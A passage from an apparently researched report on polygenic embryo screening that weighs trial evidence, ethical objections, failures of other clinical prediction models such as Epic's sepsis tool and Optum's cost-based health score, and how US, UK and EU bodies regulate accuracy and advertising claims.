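The sellers' model assumes that a couple with several embryos transfers the best one first. Some couples may instead refuse to use embryos with poor scores. The couple in the first published case transferred none of their five embryos. Others may go through another IVF cycle hoping for better embryos. ASRM warns of both, and adds that some parents may feel conflicted about an embryo they see as second best. At the ASRM debate, a genetic counsellor in the audience asked about a common situation in which the only healthy embryo has a high risk of cancer or mental illness.

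Suppose a couple has three embryos and another cycle would give them three more. If every transfer succeeded, another cycle would raise the expected gain in IQ (with a δ of 0.44) from 3.9 to 5.9 points, and lower the risk of a disease that affects 10% of people (with an R² of 21%) from 5.6% to 4.0%. The woman would have to take the drugs and have her eggs collected again, and the couple would have to pay for the cycle. Probably few couples given these figures would think another cycle worthwhile for the score alone, but nobody has measured how many have one for that reason.

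For couples who could conceive without IVF, Grebe and colleagues count the risks of IVF itself against the test, including pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), premature birth and low birth weight. Couples already having IVF and testing their embryos' chromosomes run those risks anyway, and Polyakov and colleagues agree that a score adds no medical risk for these couples. Even GeneSmith, who plans to use IVF for this purpose, says whether to do so is "much more of an open question" for couples who don't otherwise need IVF.

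The couples who run the least extra risk also tend to have the fewest embryos to choose from. At Wang, Zeng and colleagues' clinic, patients who came for chromosome tests averaged 1.7 embryos suitable for transfer per cycle, compared with 3.1 for patients being tested for single-gene disorders. In the chromosome-test group, 28% of cycles produced three or more suitable embryos.

There is little evidence on how parents use polygenic test results. Treff reported that over half of the patients in a clinical trial chose the polygenic test after counselling. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults support screening embryos for disease, while about a third support screening for other traits. Both findings show interest in the test but not what people do with the results. Genomic Prediction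 is running an observational study of up to 500 IVF patients, described in Find Trial's *Embryo genetic risk reporting during IVF*. The study can record what couples choose, but without a randomly assigned comparison group it can't show what they would have done without scores.

A randomised trial could show the effects of selling the score in two or three years. Couples with several healthy embryos would be randomly assigned to receive either polygenic scores or the usual ranking by appearance. The researchers would count births, extra cycles and unused embryos, and measure the parents' anxiety. As GeneSmith argues, the trial would provide no new evidence about the score itself.

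There is good precedent for requiring a randomised trial. Excluding embryos with abnormal chromosomes seemed certain to improve IVF, yet all but one of the randomised trials of the early method failed to show a benefit, according to ASRM. Polygenic ranking could lower birth rates. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found no significant relationship between an embryo's breast cancer score and its appearance, so couples who choose by score will often pass over the embryo that looks most likely to implant. Detecting a fall in the birth rate from 50% to 45% per transfer would take about 1,560 couples in each group. That is a large trial for this field, but much smaller than the 62,000-child trial needed for type 1 diabetes.

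### Objections that better accuracy would not answer

Some of the societies' objections are ethical, and even a perfect sibling test would not resolve them. ASRM worries that choosing against a disease stigmatises people who have it, and that companies decide which conditions count as worth avoiding by choosing what to test for. Families may come to see a later-born child as the less healthy one, and parents may steer a child according to a score, narrowing the child's choices. Forzano and colleagues want a public debate about which traits it is acceptable to select for before anyone uses the test, and ask whether the money would be better spent on research into how genes and environment interact.

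Defenders reply that parents already do a lot to give their children healthier lives and should be free to use accurate information for the same purpose. Polyakov and colleagues oppose selling the test now but see nothing inherently unethical in wanting one's child to have the best possible life. One of them, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, is known for defending the stronger principle that parents should choose the child expected to have the best life. Lee Shulman, a geneticist, argued against the test in the ASRM debate but opposed banning it. A bioethicist in the audience warned that a ban would leave the rich with access and everyone else with worse information.

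Access is already unequal because insurers don't cover the test. GeneSmith proposes cheaper IVF and perhaps public funding. If the price stays high, more accurate scores will worsen the inequality, because the people who can pay will get a better test.

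## How other high-stakes AI predictors failed the same checks

Before the first baby chosen by polygenic score was born, American hospitals were already using software to predict which patients would fall seriously ill. Independent researchers have since tested several of these products. If the products show the same gaps as embryo scores, the cause is probably how developers measure accuracy rather than genetics.

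### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum much like a polygenic score, but it used facts from the medical record instead of DNA variants. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

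In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, or about one in eight. It raised no alert in two-thirds of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis.

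Singh explained the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input.

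This inflates accuracy. Suppose doctors recognise 80 of 100 patients with sepsis and order antibiotics for them. A model that raises its score after each order will appear to find 80% of cases, but the doctors already know about those 80 patients, and the model misses the 20 who need an alert. In the Michigan data, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

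Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently, so both AUCs can be correct under their own definitions. Hospitals needed to know how well the model performed under the Michigan team's definitions.

Using a doctor's order to predict what the doctor already suspects is a form of data leakage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. One example is a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether people were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed studies that predicted civil wars. Complex models had seemed much better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once they removed the leakage. Polygenic scores at least avoid leakage from treatments such as antibiotics, because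 a diagnosis doesn't change the DNA a person inherited.

Epic's sepsis model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's predictors in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, and all five predictors had lower average AUCs than Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested first-generation models.

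That reply is fair. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from many small decision trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own data. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

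Most alerts were wrong despite a high AUC because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, about 18 in 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. To catch 60% of them, or about 11, the model also flagged roughly 40 patients without sepsis. The cutoff needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many more cases than it expected. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of the patients with sepsis.

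Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another problem by evaluating the same model in two ways on 31,951 hospital visits near Boston. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then tested, hour by hour, whether patients with higher scores at that time were more likely to develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

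Part of the reason is that patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

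The AUC of 0.62 may be unusually low. The Boston hospitals used the untuned version of the model, and Wong and colleagues' checks of individual predictions gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Still, a nurse has to decide about one patient at a particular hour, so a figure for whole stays overstates how much the model helps. Wong and colleagues' study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

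Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). A sepsis model can therefore perform well in a new health system, but a buyer cannot know in advance which models will.

### Predicting who will respond to schizophrenia drugs

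Antipsychotic drugs help some patients with schizophrenia much more than others, and doctors mostly find out who benefits by trial and error. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. It used data on 1,513 patients from five antipsychotic trials, with 217 facts about each patient, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

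The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients in remission whom the model identified and the share of other patients whom it correctly ruled out. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients the model was built on | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
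| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The second row is the most useful for judging a company's claims. Testing on held-out patients from the same study is the standard way to avoid overfitting, and it removed much of the exaggeration, but it could not show how accurate the model would be in another trial. These trials were also more alike than ordinary clinics are, because they used the same symptom scale and collected similar data.

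Chekroud and colleagues suspected that the trials differed too much for one model to fit them all. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) gave another possible explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, that the models had too many inputs for so few patients. They took 18 trials from the same archive and used only 33 inputs, mainly the patients' starting symptoms. When they added 184 columns of made-up data unrelated to the outcome, the accuracy of the type of model Chekroud's team had mainly used fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

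In this experiment, the training and test patients came from the same pool of trials, so differences between trials could not have caused the drop. The experiment shows that excess inputs could have caused the original failure, but doesn't prove that they did. With 33 inputs and more patients, a combination of five models reached 0.63 in the pooled trials and 0.68 in three further trials not used for training.

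*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) also reports models that worked in a second trial. The data came from 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and 323 Europeans in their first episode of psychosis. A model built on the American group predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that group and 63.5% in the European one. The model built on the European group did slightly better on the American group (65.7%) than on its own (62.4%). Accuracy differed by sex, ethnicity and medication.

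The 2024 result is therefore no longer good evidence that such predictions are impossible, though it does show how far a headline figure can fall. External tests are still rare in this field. Coutts and colleagues cite a review which found that most prediction models in psychiatry had not been tested on outside data and that 94.5% had a high risk of bias.

Even a model that predicts well in every trial may not help a doctor choose a drug. Among the patients with four-week results in Hieronymus and colleagues' main dataset, 36.4% of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on a placebo. More of the placebo patients had dropped out, so the real difference is probably larger. But many of the patients who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it, and a model can predict recovery well by identifying them. The doctor needs to know how much better a patient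 would do on one drug than on another.

### A health score that predicted spending

Some American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use software to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used Optum product of this kind, using its scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

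The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

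The model was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had given it, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that it did so equally well for both groups. Neither separate test data nor a comparison of accuracy by race would have exposed the fault, as long as accuracy meant predicting costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation.

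Obermeyer's team then trained a new version on health data instead of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Finding such a fault need not require much data. The 2025 paper on racial biases used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, to test a method for choosing a fairer target.

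Polygenic scores can have the same fault, and a sibling test may miss it. Researchers train disease scores on diagnoses, which depend partly on who goes to the doctor. Suppose some variants make people more anxious about their health, so they have more blood tests and doctors diagnose more of their diabetes. The sibling with more of these variants would be diagnosed more often, and the score would pass a within-family test even if the siblings had the same blood sugar. It is unclear how much this matters for real disease scores, but a buyer can ask how the company defined the disease and whether the score also predicts a direct measurement.

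### Grading embryos from images

Software that grades embryos from images is the predictor most similar to a polygenic embryo score, because both rank a single couple's embryos. Its measured accuracy also depends heavily on which embryos are in the test set. If the set includes embryos that the clinic discarded as obviously failing, the software can get a high AUC by separating them from healthy ones. Embryologists can already do that easily, but choosing between two embryos that both look good is hard.

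Clinics can test embryo-selection software properly because they know within weeks whether a transfer has led to a pregnancy. Illingworth and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, randomly assigned 1,066 patients to have their embryo chosen by software or by embryologists. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the software and 48.2% with the embryologists. The trial was designed to show that the software was at most five percentage points worse, but the results could not rule out a larger gap. The software was much faster, which may be reason enough for a clinic to use it, but the trial gives patients no evidence that paying for it would improve their chance of pregnancy.

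The trial compared the software with what clinics already do. Companies quote the expected gains from polygenic scores relative to an embryo picked at random, which is a weaker comparison.

### What the failures have in common

In each case, the developers tested a comparison that was easy to score with their data, and users relied on the result for a different comparison. The education score that Okbay and colleagues tested fits the same pattern.

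| Predictor | Comparison behind the headline figure | Comparison the user needs | Result of the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Patients whom doctors treated and billed for sepsis, against others | Patients whose sepsis doctors have yet to notice, against others | AUC of 0.63 instead of 0.76–0.83 |
| Schizophrenia models | Patients in one trial | New patients elsewhere | Balanced accuracy of 0.54 instead of 0.72 |
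| Optum's health score | Expensive and cheap patients | Sick and healthy patients | Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions at the same score |
| Polygenic score for education | Unrelated people | Siblings | About 31% of R² remained |

This could happen without the sellers lying. Hospitals already had billing codes and insurance claims, but someone has to work out who was really ill. Similarly, biobanks contain far more unrelated people than siblings.

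The causes differ, so no single test would have caught every failure. A test at another hospital would have exposed the failure of Epic's first model only if the researchers had also changed the definition of sepsis. More data from more places would have made Optum's score better at predicting the wrong outcome. A sibling test controls for family background, the main problem for education scores, but it doesn't show whether a score is portable or whether the recorded trait is the one parents care about.

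### Where polygenic scores differ

Polygenic scores are much easier to test than the other predictors because siblings inherit their parents' genetic variants at random, which creates a natural experiment. Hospitals have nothing comparable for sepsis, since patients do not get infections at random. Companies that sell embryo scores therefore have less excuse for publishing only accuracy figures from the general population.

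Polygenic predictions take much longer to check than sepsis predictions. A hospital finds out within days whether a patient flagged for sepsis had it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, outsiders published the Michigan test in 2021, and Epic replaced the model a year later. Clinicians on the wards had not noticed how poorly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which makes it impossible to judge accuracy across thousands. Parents are in a worse position, because they will see only one or two children and wait decades to learn whether they develop most of the diseases.

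The choice of an embryo is also permanent once a child is born, whereas a hospital can switch a model off. But hospitals don't always use that option, and it protects people only if someone is checking the model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, according to Epic's figures.

The future child is the person most affected by an embryo score but can't consent to it. Adult patients may also be scored without their knowledge, as Obermeyer and colleagues note that many don't know health-care algorithms are in use, but an adult can question a decision or see another doctor. Choosing a different embryo would have produced a different person, so it is hard to say that an inaccurate score harmed the child by leading to the "wrong" choice. The harm to parents is clearer, since they may pay tens of thousands of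 dollars or go through another IVF cycle because of an inflated accuracy claim. The child may also grow up with a risk estimate they never asked for.

A useless polygenic score also does less direct damage in one respect. Optum's algorithm diverted help from sick people, and a false sepsis alert takes up a nurse's time. Choosing an embryo by a score with no accuracy is the same as choosing at random with respect to the disease, so the harm comes from what the couple gives up to follow the score, such as an embryo more likely to implant. A score that is consistently wrong in one direction, as can happen when a parent has mixed ancestry, is more dangerous.

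## Who checks these claims now

In the United States, no public body has to confirm that an embryo score works between siblings, or in people of a customer's ancestry, before a company sells it. Several bodies check related things, such as how well the laboratory reads DNA or whether an advertisement misleads. Other countries mostly restrict what clinics may do with embryos, so accuracy comes up only when someone sends the data abroad.

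| Body | What it checks | When | Accuracy between siblings or by ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory inspectors (CLIA) | Whether the laboratory reads DNA correctly | Every two years | No |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether medical devices are safe and effective | Before sale, but not for embryo scores so far | No |
| New York State | Laboratory methods, and whether a test's results mean anything medically | Before a laboratory tests samples from the state | No specific rule |
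| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whether advertising deceives | After the advertisement runs | Only if the claim depends on it |
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Whether evidence supports an advertisement | After the advertisement runs | Only if the claim depends on it |
| UK fertility regulator | Whether the purpose of an embryo test is lawful | Before a clinic tests | Clinics may not use the scores |
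| European Union assessors | Whether a diagnostic test performs as its maker states | Before sale | In the intended users, but not between siblings |

### What a laboratory certificate covers

American laboratories that test human samples for medical purposes need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA. A laboratory that designs its own test must measure how often the test gives the right reading and how well repeat runs agree before using it. Inspectors visit about every two years to check the records of these measurements, the equipment and the staff's qualifications.

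For a DNA test, the "right reading" means the right letters. A laboratory can show this by testing a reference sample with a known sequence. The inspection does not cover what the letters predict. A hypertension score with a liability R² of 0.6% would pass as easily as one with an R² of 15%, because the laboratory reads the DNA the same way for both. In Grebe and colleagues' terms, CLIA covers analytical validity but not clinical validity.

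It isn't entirely clear whether CLIA applies to embryo tests, since the law covers laboratory tests on materials from the human body done to assess the health of human beings. Leading embryo-testing laboratories hold CLIA certificates anyway and mention them in their marketing. Certification gives a buyer some assurance about the DNA data, but it doesn't support a claim about IQ or diabetes.

### The FDA's 2024 rule and its fall

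The FDA reviews many diagnostic test kits before manufacturers can sell them. For decades it chose not to apply most of its requirements to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. Most genetic tests are laboratory-developed. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out the exemption over four years.

On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that a laboratory performing a test provides a service, while Congress had given the FDA power to regulate devices. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulations.

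The rule would have done little for embryo buyers at first. The FDA planned to exempt most tests already on sale when it published the rule, unless laboratories changed them significantly. It would not have required applications for new high-risk tests until November 2027, or for other new tests until May 2028. Nucleus could therefore have launched Origin in 2025 and Vitruvian in 2026 without a review. The rule's loss matters because the FDA would have had to review new products from 2028 onwards, including how their makers had measured accuracy.

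Congress could give the FDA the same power by passing a law. Members introduced a bill to do this, the VALID Act, several times between 2020 and 2023, but it did not become law.

### Software that works from someone else's data

The Texas ruling protects laboratories, but Nucleus's embryo product began as software that worked from another laboratory's data. A software company needs a different argument for staying outside the FDA's control. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, gave one in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025). He argued that the company doesn't recommend which embryo to implant and that its trait analyses aren't medical diagnoses.

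The part of the argument about traits is stronger. Under American law, a product is a device mainly because of its intended use, such as diagnosing or preventing a disease, and a prediction of eye colour has no such purpose. A predicted risk of diabetes, sold to couples who want a child without diabetes, is much closer to the definition. Orchid could not make the argument about traits because it scores only diseases.

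Declining to recommend an embryo seems to me a weak defence, because a list of embryos ranked by risk leads most couples to the same choice a recommendation would. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, but only software for health professionals who can check the reasoning behind its suggestions, not for parents reading a report at home.

In 2013 the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing genetic health reports based on saliva tests to consumers until it had authorisation, which the company later obtained for particular reports. The agency does not appear to have taken similar action against a seller of embryo scores.

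If the FDA treated these scores as devices, its rules on updating AI products would also apply. Normally a manufacturer has to submit a new application before making a significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead file a predetermined change control plan with its first application. The FDA's guidance for AI software calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application.

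A plan like this would suit polygenic scores. A company could state that it will refit its weights whenever a larger GWAS comes out, test every version on the same set of siblings, and release a new version only if δ has not fallen for any disease or ancestry group. At present a company can replace its model whenever it likes. Nucleus released Vitruvian 11 months after Origin, and *Nucleus Genomics*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, mentions updates to the height, BMI and IQ scores across its products in September 2026. Two couples who bought the same service a few months apart may therefore have received rankings from different models, and no outside body had to check that the later model was better.

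### New York's own approval scheme

New York State regulates laboratory tests more strictly than the federal government does. A laboratory anywhere in the country needs a state permit before it can test samples from New York. If the FDA has not cleared or approved a test, state reviewers may also examine the evidence for it, including whether its results are medically meaningful. This is the closest the United States comes to checking an embryo score before sale, although the requirements apply to laboratory tests in general and do not specifically address sibling comparisons.

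The scheme does not stop companies from advertising. According to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025), Nucleus put up more than 1,000 advertisements in the New York subway in November 2025, even though it could not offer its services in the state. Many passengers live or work within reach of a clinic in New Jersey or Connecticut, where no equivalent state review applies.

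### The FTC's standard for health claims

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising in almost any industry. For health claims, it expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means research done objectively by qualified people, using methods that experts in the field accept. The company must have that evidence before it makes the claim. The FTC also judges what an ordinary reader would understand from the whole advertisement, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive.

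One of Nucleus's subway slogans, "IQ is 50% genetic", is a debatable but plausible estimate of heritability. It is irrelevant to how well the company can rank embryos, because scores capture only part of what genes contribute. The comparable figure for Herasight's IQ score is at most 21%. A passenger who sees "50%" above the name of a company that scores embryos could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the product.

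The evidence that would satisfy the FTC is harder to predict. The agency generally expects randomised trials for claims that a product improves health. A seller would offer sibling tests instead, though ASRM holds that current evidence does not support clinical use. The outcome could depend on the claim's wording, because "Our score ranks siblings correctly more often than chance" is far easier to support than "screening will halve your child's risk".

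The FTC has already dealt with an accuracy claim that failed in the same way as many polygenic ones. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the model for academic writing, and that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general text. The 98% figure did not apply to many of the texts customers would check. A company selling embryo screening makes a similar mistake when it quotes accuracy among unrelated Europeans to a Nigerian couple.

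The FTC issued a final order against TruHeight, which sells supplements marketed as helping children grow. *The Ad Standard* (August 2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Simpson Thacher, described the order as a reminder that health claims about children and teenagers remain high-risk for advertisers. That warning is also relevant to companies that predict the height of children not yet born.

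The FTC's ability to recover money for customers has weakened. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual route through the federal courts to obtain refunds. In spring 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court vacated a false-advertising order that the FTC had issued through its in-house process. Simpson Thacher noted that this makes specific FTC rules more valuable, because the agency can seek money from companies that break them. The FTC has no rule on genetic predictions.

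It also has limited staff and picks few cases. A 2026 opinion piece in Live Science argues that misleading advertising has few repercussions in practice. It adds that little forces companies to disclose which studies their services rely on, and that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before couples use it to choose an embryo.

### The advertising industry's ruling on Nucleus

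The National Advertising Division (NAD), a private body, has gone further than any government agency in checking these claims. It is part of BBB National Programs, a nonprofit through which American advertisers regulate themselves. A competitor can bring a case, or NAD can open one from its own monitoring. NAD asks the advertiser for its evidence and decides whether that evidence supports the messages consumers would reasonably take from the advertisement.

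In a finding published on September 11, 2026, NAD decided that Nucleus's marketing for its IVF+ service overstated how accurately the company could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

The finding covers both the strongest and the weakest predictions Nucleus offers. Disease scores mostly keep their accuracy when used to compare siblings, but IQ scores lose some of theirs. Eye colour should be among the easier traits to predict, because a few variants distinguish blue eyes from brown very well, although they are much worse at identifying green and hazel. Even a useful prediction can be oversold, for example if an advertisement for a good diabetes score implies that it shows for certain whether a child will get diabetes.

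NAD recommended that Nucleus modify its claims, which suggests that more careful versions could be acceptable. Its decision on another health test in March 2026 gives an idea of what careful means. Viome sells a home test for biomarkers, or molecular signs, associated with early mouth and throat cancer. As BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (2026) explains, NAD accepted Viome's claim of "high accuracy" in detecting the biomarkers but objected to other parts of the advertising:

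- Ordinary readers might not distinguish detecting a biomarker from detecting cancer. NAD wanted Viome to state close to the claim that the test does not diagnose cancer.
- Viome had to disclose clearly the limitations of the study behind its claim.
- Viome had claimed "substantially higher sensitivity and specificity" than a conventional oral exam. NAD recommended dropping this because the evidence on how well the exams perform was too limited.

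All three points carry over to embryo scores. Having a high score for a trait is different from having the trait, and the limitations worth disclosing would include the ancestry of the people in the test and whether they were siblings. A claim that the scores work better than another way of choosing embryos would need good evidence about both methods.

Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board, and a recent case took about two months. On March 16, 2026, NAD recommended that the supplement company Niagen change or drop several claims, including "clinically proven" ones (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen NAD+*, 2026). Niagen appealed, the board's panel ruled in May, and the company said it would comply, according to BBB National Programs. On a similar timetable, the board would have ruled on Nucleus by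 mid-November, but no ruling appears to have come out by early December.

That month, CBS News reported that Nucleus was still promising to help parents "have your best baby". The slogan gives no accuracy figure, so it would be hard to challenge with a sibling test.

The scheme has two weaknesses for buyers. First, it is voluntary. If a company refuses to take part or ignores the recommendation, NAD can only refer the case to the FTC or other authorities, which don't have to act. NAD can't impose fines or order refunds. Second, it acts only after an advertisement has run. Nucleus's subway campaign began ten months before the decision, and a couple who chose an embryo in that time can't reverse the choice.

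Third, a company can end a case without a ruling by withdrawing the claims. Procter & Gamble challenged the performance claims for a competing fertility monitor called Mira, and in August 2026 Mira's maker agreed to drop all of them permanently. NAD never reviewed the claims on their merits, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge, Quanovate Tech Voluntarily Discontinues Mira Fertility Monitor* (2026). The withdrawal protects future customers from the advertisements, but existing customers don't learn whether the figures were right.

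NAD will probably see more cases like the one against Nucleus. *Annual Report National Advertising Division 2025* (BBB National Programs, 2026) mentions a large number of challenges to health claims about significant medical conditions. *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that NAD says it has made advertising about AI a priority. Embryo sellers that advertise "AI" health predictions are making both kinds of claims.

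### Private lawsuits

Customers can sue, but they have to show that the seller harmed them. In 2026 a chain of fertility clinics defeated a proposed class action over its marketing of embryo tests. According to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*, a federal judge in Colorado found that none of the patients claimed their own tests were inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy.

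The same reasoning would be a serious obstacle for buyers of polygenic scores. A patient whose chromosome test was wrong might find out within months, for example from a second test. A couple who chose an embryo by its heart disease score will wait decades to learn whether their child develops the disease, and one child's illness can't prove a predicted risk wrong.

A customer might do better to claim that the company charged for accuracy the score did not have. The customer would then need to prove only that the score was less accurate than advertised, which a re-test in a biobank can show without any child falling ill. Herasight's re-test of Nucleus's older hypertension score is the kind of evidence such a case would need, though the court would want it from someone other than a competitor. It is uncertain whether the Colorado judge would have accepted this kind of argument.

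At least one law firm, Migliaccio & Rathod, is looking for clients for a possible lawsuit. On its page *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*, the firm alleges that both companies overstate how reliable their scores are. The page is an advertisement, so it is not evidence against either company.

### The United Kingdom's ban and the route around it

British law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo. The main one is to look for a particular genetic or chromosomal abnormality that the embryo is at risk of having. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), must also be satisfied that people with the abnormality face a significant risk of serious disability or illness. The HFEA keeps a list of the conditions it has approved, including Huntington's disease.

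A polygenic score does not fit this test, because everyone carries thousands of the variants it uses and there is no single abnormality to find. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares ten countries and finds that only the UK explicitly outlaws testing embryos to calculate polygenic scores. The reasons are that this use fails the legal criteria and that the scientific evidence does not support it. An accurate sibling test would address only the second reason.

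The ban applies to clinics, but some patients have found a way around it. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples had used data protection law to demand the raw genetic data from their embryos' tests, then sent the files to an American company for scoring. Clinics can lawfully test embryos for abnormal chromosomes, and methods like Herasight's need only the data from that test and the parents' DNA. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten described a similar route for American customers of Genomic Prediction.

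A British clinic can't use the scores to select an embryo, but its staff may not know why a couple prefers a particular one. The couple also loses some protection, because the HFEA does not check the accuracy of scores it bans, nor do the American authorities, and the couple's own doctors may be reluctant to discuss the report.

### The European Union

On paper, the EU has the strictest accuracy requirements. Its regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices has applied since May 26, 2022, and covers both software and test kits, including tests that give information about a predisposition to a disease. Human genetic tests belong to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent assessor (a notified body) must review them before sale. Manufacturers of class C tests that were already on the market under the old rules have until December 31, 2028, to comply, if they met certain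 earlier deadlines.

The manufacturer must supply evidence that what the test measures is associated with the condition, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results match patients' conditions in the intended population. The third requirement covers much of what CLIA leaves out. An assessor could reasonably reject a score tested only on Europeans if the manufacturer intends to sell it to everyone. But the regulation does not mention siblings, so an assessor who did not realise that the score was intended for choosing between siblings could accept accuracy figures from unrelated people.

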